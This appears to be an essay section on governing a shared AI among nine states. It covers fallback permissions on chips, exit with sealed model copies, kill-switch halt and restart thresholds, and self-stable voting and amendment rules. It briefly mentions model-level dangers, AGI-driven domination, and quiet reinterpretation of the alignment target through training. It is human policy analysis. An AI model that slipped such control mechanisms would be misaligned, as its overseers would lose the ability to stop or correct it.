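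Sometimes it is better for an agreement to continue until the parties change it than to expire. In the budget model of *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending*, two parties divide public money each year, and both can expect to do better if a shared programme continues by default. This happens when the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their views are fairly close. A party that may soon lose power has good reason to value a programme that its rival can't simply allow to lapse. Members of a shared AI might value a guarantee that the model will serve them all equally for the same reason, so it would make little sense to have them renegotiate it every three months.

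### A restricted version as the fallback

Chips with expired rules could return to a permanent set of basic permissions instead of locking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) compares these permissions to a "bill of rights". They would allow any work on groups of chips too small to be dangerous. On larger groups, they would allow only specific tasks that authorities had already approved, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

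A hospital could then go on using an approved model while governments argued about the next one. Most chips that only run finished models might never need more than these permissions, and a lapse would mainly interrupt research. Aarne and Petrie think this could make a separate extension rule unnecessary. It could also make states more willing to accept supermajority voting, because an outvoted state could fall back on the basic permissions instead of adopting rules it disliked. But Aarne and Petrie doubt a major power would accept this fallback for long if it meant giving up research on the most advanced AI.

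The fallback protects people only if it is permanent, because approvers who could rewrite it could also remove the protection. But they then have no reliable way to close a loophole discovered later. Petrie and colleagues add that approving a model irrevocably is risky because its full potential for misuse may not be known until long after its release. The faults that Anthropic found in its models months after testing them suggest that this is a serious problem. Aarne and Petrie also expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into the first chips.

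The founders of a shared AI would also have to consider which members the fallback's restrictions would hurt most. A fallback that switches off military planning but leaves medical advice running might be worth 80 units to one member and 20 to another, so the first could wait comfortably while the second became desperate for an agreement. In Merkel and Vanberg's experiment, unequal fallbacks made talks under unanimity more likely to collapse. A fallback that hurts all nine members about equally should therefore be safer than one that is mild on average but very uneven.

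A ratchet, a rule under which restrictions can only loosen, could arise without anyone planning it if chip owners were able to refuse updates, because they would install only those that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet is unsuitable in many cases, because governments would often want to start with loose rules and tighten them once evidence confirmed a danger. Governments also could not add a kind of safeguard that nobody had thought of at the beginning.

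### A default that changes with the evidence

Founders don't need to use one default for every situation. In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) study two parties that bargain over public spending while their priorities change. They find that always continuing spending by default and always letting it lapse are both typically inefficient. Expiry dates can help, as can terms set in advance for different circumstances.

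The nine members could keep the old version running by default, but switch to a restricted version if independent testers confirm a serious fault. Members who wanted the full version back would then have to collect votes for it. Without this rule, the members worried about the fault would have to collect votes for a change.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a switch like this. The United Nations lifted sanctions, but they would return 30 days after a party to the agreement reported serious violations, unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the drafters designed this to prevent a veto. A permanent member could block a resolution to continue the relief, but could not block the return of the sanctions.

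France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025. The following month, continuing the sanctions relief required nine votes, but only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September, but Russia and China deny that anyone validly triggered their return. In June 2026, Council members were still arguing over whether the sanctions existed, and the committee responsible for them could not work normally, according to the UN press release *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

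Engineers could make a shared AI switch versions automatically, so a member could not ignore the change as states can ignore sanctions. This would settle which version runs on the day of the dispute, but the losing side could still reject the testers' finding and stop contributing chips or money.

### Leaving with a copy

Buchanan and Tullock thought that people who can move to another group are better protected from both costs of collective decisions. In the chapter on decision-making costs published by Econlib, they argue that a majority can't harm a member by more than it would cost that member to leave, and that nobody will spend more on bargaining with stubborn partners than it would cost to find more agreeable ones. They compare this to a competitive market, where haggling gains little because each side can deal with someone else. In the table of defaults, the right to leave with a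 copy keeps the price of the ninth vote down to 48 units.

In the same chapter, Buchanan and Tullock also explain when this remedy fails. They prefer small groups that people can choose between, but accept large ones where a decision has overwhelmingly important effects on outsiders. A powerful AI may well meet that condition, because a member that leaves with the weights can remove the safety limits, and the other eight share the danger. Extra copies also give thieves more targets. If each copy has an independent 3% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 3% with one copy to 24% with nine. Even an unused right to leave could weaken the limits, because a bold member could threaten to leave unless the others relaxed them.

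Some designs would make copying the model impossible. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant handles only part of the model, and the parts keep changing so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. Forethought's plan is less strict because two thirds of the founders can decrypt the weights. Six of the nine could leave together with a working model, but three unhappy founders could not. A right to leave would therefore give the least protection to the members most likely to be outvoted.

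Petrie and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a developer gives another state permanent private use of a model on particular secure chips, but the state can't alter the model, pass it on or remove its safeguards. A member leaving a shared AI could take a sealed copy of this kind. Its hospitals and ministries would keep working, but the member would still lose something by leaving, because the copy would fall behind newer versions. Repairs would also be awkward, because if the remaining members could force a repair on the copy, they could use the same power to disable it. Without that power, a dangerous fault might stay in the copy permanently.

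Slow exits are easier to manage than sudden ones. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave their scheme by producing unrestricted ones, which would give the others time to respond. They also suggest spreading chip production so that no state or bloc could do this alone. That would make the agreement last longer, but it would also give a state already uneasy about being outvoted another reason not to sign.

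### Stopping with few votes and restarting with more

Some dangers leave no time for a vote, so the founders could let a few members halt the AI immediately and require a larger number to restart it. Forethought's plan includes kill switches mainly in case the United States tries to take full control of the data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "controllable pause button", in which chips stop or slow severely once they have used up their licensed computing, unless an authority grants more.

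Suppose the nine members judge independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a real danger and a 2% chance in any month of mistaking something harmless for one.

| Members needed to halt the AI | Chance they halt a real danger | Chance of a false alarm in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.06% |

Requiring a second member removes more than 90% of false alarms and misses very few real dangers. The gain would be smaller if members relied on the same evidence.

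Requiring a second member to agree to a halt also makes extortion harder. Suppose nine members each lose 1 unit for every day the AI is offline, and the group needs three days to arrange a restart. A member that can halt the AI alone can threaten the other eight with a total loss of 24 units while risking only 3 itself. If they give in, it can make the same threat again.

The restart threshold determines how long members can keep the AI off to force a concession. In a group of n members, let h be the number needed to halt the AI and r the number needed to restart it. If h + r is greater than n, the members who halted it can also keep it off, because too few others remain to restart it. For example, if two of nine members can halt the AI and eight must agree to restart it, any two can keep it off indefinitely unless the others meet their demands. If only seven must agree, the remaining members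 can restart it without the pair, but only unanimously, so each of them gains a veto. A threshold of six leaves one vote to spare, but the AI will then restart when three members correctly see a danger and the other six don't.

The founders could further reduce the value of the threat by making a halt activate the restricted version. If that version keeps 60% of the normal benefit, the other members' loss from a three-day halt falls from 24 units to 9.6. The founders would still need a full stop in case the model itself behaved dangerously, and an extortionist would prefer to use that power.

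They could also suspend the halting rights of members that raise false alarms, but a member that feared losing its rights might hesitate when it saw a real danger. It seems better to suspend them only after independent testers have found two of a member's halts groundless. Each member could then make one empty threat without a penalty, but that is probably worth accepting in order to hear about real dangers early.

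## Who may change the threshold

A seven-of-nine rule gives any three members a veto, unless a simple majority of five can repeal the rule. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021) describe a group that needs two thirds of the votes for ordinary decisions but only a simple majority to amend that requirement. If three fifths of the members want something the two-thirds rule blocks, they can lower the threshold to three fifths and then pass it. Abramowitz and colleagues also warn that members may revolt against rules that are too hard to change.

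According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, the thirteen states never managed to amend the Articles of Confederation, which ended in something like a revolt. The delegates who drafted the replacement bypassed the Articles' unanimity rule by declaring that the new constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. The founders of a shared AI might prefer a demanding but usable amendment procedure to one that members eventually ignore.

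### Rules that survive their own vote

A voting rule is self-stable if a group would keep it when using it to vote on a replacement. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Barberà and Jackson ask which rules pass this test when members differ in how often they want change. Each member prefers the rule under which that member is most likely to get its way, which is the measure Rae used.

If all nine members are equally likely to favour an update, and decide independently, each does best under simple majority. They would all vote to replace any other threshold with it, so simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This is true whether they each favour half of all updates or a tenth.

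The result changes when members differ. Suppose five cautious members each favour 20% of updates and four eager members each favour 80%. The last column gives the largest number of members who would vote for any one replacement.

| Votes required | Cautious member gets its way | Eager member gets its way | Votes for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.0% | 52.9% | 5 |
| 6 | 79.6% | 31.9% | 5 |
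| 7 | 80.8% | 22.5% | 4 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 20.3% | 9 |
| 9 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 9 |

If the same threshold applies to ordinary updates and to changes to the threshold itself, a simple majority rule is unstable, because the five cautious members have enough votes to raise the threshold to seven. A threshold of six is stable because only five members want to raise it to seven. A threshold of seven is also stable. Thresholds of eight and nine are unstable because even the cautious members do slightly better under seven, so they too would vote to lower the threshold.

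Five votes are enough to raise the threshold to seven, but the four eager members would then need seven votes to lower it. A self-stable rule is also not necessarily a good one. The nine members' average chance of getting their way falls from 61% under simple majority to 55% under seven of nine.

If amendments have their own threshold, an ordinary threshold survives when changing it takes more votes than the last column shows. A simple majority rule survives if six members must agree to change it, and a seven-of-nine rule survives even if five members can change it. No amendment threshold protects a rule that requires eight or nine votes, because all the members want to get rid of it.

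Some groups have no self-stable rule. Suppose three of five members favour half of all updates, one favours a third of them and one favours a fifth. When decisions need three votes, the first three members do better with a threshold of two and can vote for it. The other two then have enough votes to restore three. Thresholds of one, four and five are not self-stable either. This cycle is possible only if the group allows thresholds below a majority, which it should avoid anyway. If the group allows only majorities and supermajorities, at least one self-stable threshold always exists in this model.

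The abstract of Barberà and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* states that many societies have no self-stable constitution that uses the same threshold for ordinary decisions and amendments. It calls such constitutions "dangerously simplistic", and adds that a self-stable constitution always exists if the two thresholds may differ. Gafni's later summary simplifies these findings by reporting that simple majority is the unique stable rule when the thresholds are the same. That holds if members are equally likely to favour change, but not in general.

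### When a vote can redistribute power

Barberà and Jackson compare only rules that give members equal votes. Gafni drops that restriction and finds that only dictatorship is sure to survive, assuming that members are independent and favour half of all proposals. The proof also assumes that members look just one step ahead and may vote for either of two rules when they are indifferent between them.

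An example with three members, A, B and C, who decide by majority shows how the proof works. Someone proposes letting A and B each pass updates alone. A would gain when only A supports an update and lose equally often when only B does, so A is indifferent to the proposal. B is indifferent for the same reason. If both happen to vote yes, the proposal passes against C's wishes. A can then use its new power to make itself the sole decision-maker.

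Real members would probably not support a strange rule that does nothing for them. Gafni therefore also considers members who keep the existing rule when they are indifferent, but asks whether it would survive every possible shared belief about future votes. Among rules where extra support never defeats a proposal, only three kinds pass:

- One member decides everything.
- Three members decide by majority among themselves.
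- One member has a veto and needs one partner, sometimes from a limited list, to pass anything.

Under each of the last two rules, a pair that can pass a change already gets its way whenever its members agree. A new rule could only help one member by making the other worse off, so they won't both vote for it.

Surviving under every possible belief is a very demanding test, and Gafni also proves that every weighted voting rule survives under at least one belief. The results therefore don't imply that nine equal members must end up with a dictator, but they do suggest that equal votes need additional protection.

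Anticipating later changes helps somewhat. In the three-member example, A might reject the first proposal for fear that B would seize power before A did. Gafni calculated the effect in groups of three to five with weighted votes. In groups of four and five, additional rules became stable, including some that served the members better. There is no general proof for larger groups.

A separate amending rule helps more. In Gafni's model, if changing the ordinary rule takes unanimity, no shared belief would lead a group of nine to replace simple majority, but some would lead it to replace a threshold of seven or more. Suppose the members form three blocs of three, and each update benefits two blocs and harms the third, with each bloc harmed equally often. Under seven of nine, nothing passes, and each bloc gets its way a third of the time. Under simple majority, everything passes, and each bloc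 gets its way two thirds of the time. All nine would therefore vote to switch. That kind of instability seems harmless, because nobody loses protection without consenting.

European governments have given up vetoes in much this way. Gafni cites a textbook account in which Britain's Conservative Party accepted majority voting in some areas because other countries' vetoes were blocking the market liberalisation it wanted.

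Whether equal voting lasts also depends on what members gain from the system. In another of Gafni's models, a ruling group can shrink or expand. If its members care only about dividing the benefits, a majority always gains by removing the rest, until one or two are left. If they care only about reaching correct decisions, and each is right more than half the time, all nine members stay, because a larger odd-numbered group makes fewer mistakes. Founders could therefore make equal voting more durable by fixing each member's share of computing time outside the ordinary voting process and requiring any change to those shares to meet the amendment threshold.

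### Testing a change against the old rule and the new one

*In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) proposes an "anti-hypocrisy" requirement that a change to the voting rule should have to meet both the old threshold and the new one. Raising the threshold from five to seven would take seven votes, and so would lowering it from seven to five. The five cautious members in the earlier example could no longer impose a seven-vote rule by themselves.

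The procedure starts from simple majority, the lowest threshold at which two incompatible proposals can't both pass. It then moves to the highest number k for which at least k members want a threshold of k or more. Suppose two of the nine members want a threshold of five, one wants six, three want seven, two want eight and one wants nine. Seven members want at least six, so a six-vote rule passes. Only six want at least seven, one short of the number needed, so the threshold stays at six. The procedure assumes that each member has one favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction.

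A minority that needs protection may not have the votes to get it. Three members that fear being outvoted, for example, would need four others to vote for a seven-vote rule. States would probably insist on that rule before joining, and Abramowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a group could start from unanimity instead. Their double test would still be useful in a group that started at seven, because five members could not then lower the threshold.

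Abramowitz and colleagues also assume that membership is fixed. If five of the nine members could admit new ones, they could get around a seven-ninths threshold by adding nine allies, which would give them exactly the required 14 of 18 votes. Admitting or expelling members should therefore take at least as many votes as changing the threshold.

### Does a harder procedure mean fewer amendments?

In theory, raising the threshold makes more of a constitution impossible to change. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* illustrates this with a seven-member legislature. Donald Lutz's 1994 study of American states and other countries found that constitutions with harder amendment procedures changed less often.

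Later research found a much weaker connection. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that the formal rule predicted constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", the shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured amendment culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. But countries often keep the same amendment procedure when they adopt a new constitution, so the past rate may partly reflect the procedure. It could also reflect lasting political divisions.

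*What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* compares survey-based measures of culture with amendment rates across up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. More individualistic societies amended their constitutions more often, and societies that disliked uncertainty amended them less often. The paper also notes that measures of how hard a constitution is to amend under its formal rules often fail to predict amendment rates, or predict the opposite of what happens. One reason may be that researchers disagree about how to measure difficulty. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* points out that the competing indices correlate only weakly with one another.

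Thresholds still matter despite these findings. A count of amendments leaves out proposals that nobody made because they had no chance, and a minor correction adds as much to it as a loss of basic rights. Two constitutions could change equally often while one protected minorities far better. But the evidence does suggest that the founders of a shared AI can't predict the pace of change from the threshold alone. A seven-vote threshold might allow regular revisions among nine states with similar interests but none among nine rivals.

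A group may also change its rules in practice without amending them. National courts reinterpret clauses, and the people who train a shared AI could do the same. If the alignment target requires the model to treat members "fairly", engineers who choose new training examples can change what that word means without a vote. A high amendment threshold would make this more tempting, so members would need to test the model's behaviour as well as protect its written principles.

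### Founding a project before its abilities are known

The founders of a shared AI have to choose an amendment threshold when they know little about what the system will do. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda on rules for AI agents that manage buildings, suggests comparing the worst plausible costs of each rule instead of the expected costs. In the nine-member cost example, suppose external cost could be up to twice the original figure and decision cost up to four times. The worst-case totals for thresholds from five to nine are 51.2, 42, 40, 50 and 96, so seven is still best. If external cost could be ten times the original figure, eight is best. The founders still have to guess how high these costs could go, which is what they know least about.

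Forethought's plan, written by MacAskill, would instead make the founding treaty temporary. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving the project's goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AGI has not been achieved in time, the deadline is 2045. *AGI and World Government* argues that people would design better institutions after more thought and with the AI's help. The model is again Intelsat, whose 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary.

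States may accept terms for a few years that they would refuse to accept permanently, and a fixed date obliges them to revisit mistakes that nobody would otherwise have enough votes to reopen. Intelsat's experience is mildly encouraging. Its interim agreement aimed for permanent arrangements by 1970. These took effect in 1973, and the old rules continued until then. The permanent agreement also limited the voting power of the largest member.

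The timing is less reassuring for AI. *AGI and World Government* warns that the first project to build AGI might quickly gain enough power to dominate the rest of the world. If one member controlled most of that power in practice, it could dictate the permanent terms five years later. The founders' kill switches and shares of the encrypted weights are meant to prevent this, but the other members would depend on these safeguards working throughout the most dangerous period.

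The draft treaty also sets no default outcome if the talks fail. If the interim terms simply continued, the United States would keep its majority of the votes and could comfortably wait. If the whole agreement lapsed, the members with the best alternatives would have the advantage. The draft does not specify how many votes are needed to approve the permanent arrangements. If they counted as a treaty amendment, two thirds of the voting shares would be enough, without a separate majority of founders. An expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived, and appointing that committee is not on the draft's list of major decisions. The United States could therefore appoint the committee alone and influence when the five years begin.

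Waiting gives the members better information about the AI but also shows them who stands to gain from each rule. The oil companies in Wyoming agreed more easily before drilling because none of them knew whose land held the most oil. By the same reasoning, founders should agree before the AI is built on the terms that divide power, including each member's protection from hostile use, the threshold for changing that protection, and the rules for admitting new members. They can leave technical limits and testing procedures for later, because understanding the system matters more for those rules than keeping members unaware of who will gain.

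An interim treaty could work on this basis with a few additions. The members could hold their first review before AGI arrives, while they still depend on one another, and hold others every few years instead of treating one later settlement as final. If a review failed, safety fixes could continue under the interim rules, but the group could not approve new uses, or alter the alignment target except to repair a confirmed fault. Members happy with the old terms would lose something by refusing to negotiate, and a member that rejected every offer could not shut down services the others relied on. A state content to keep the AI unchanged could still hold out, so the founders would have to freeze only terms that all nine members could live with.
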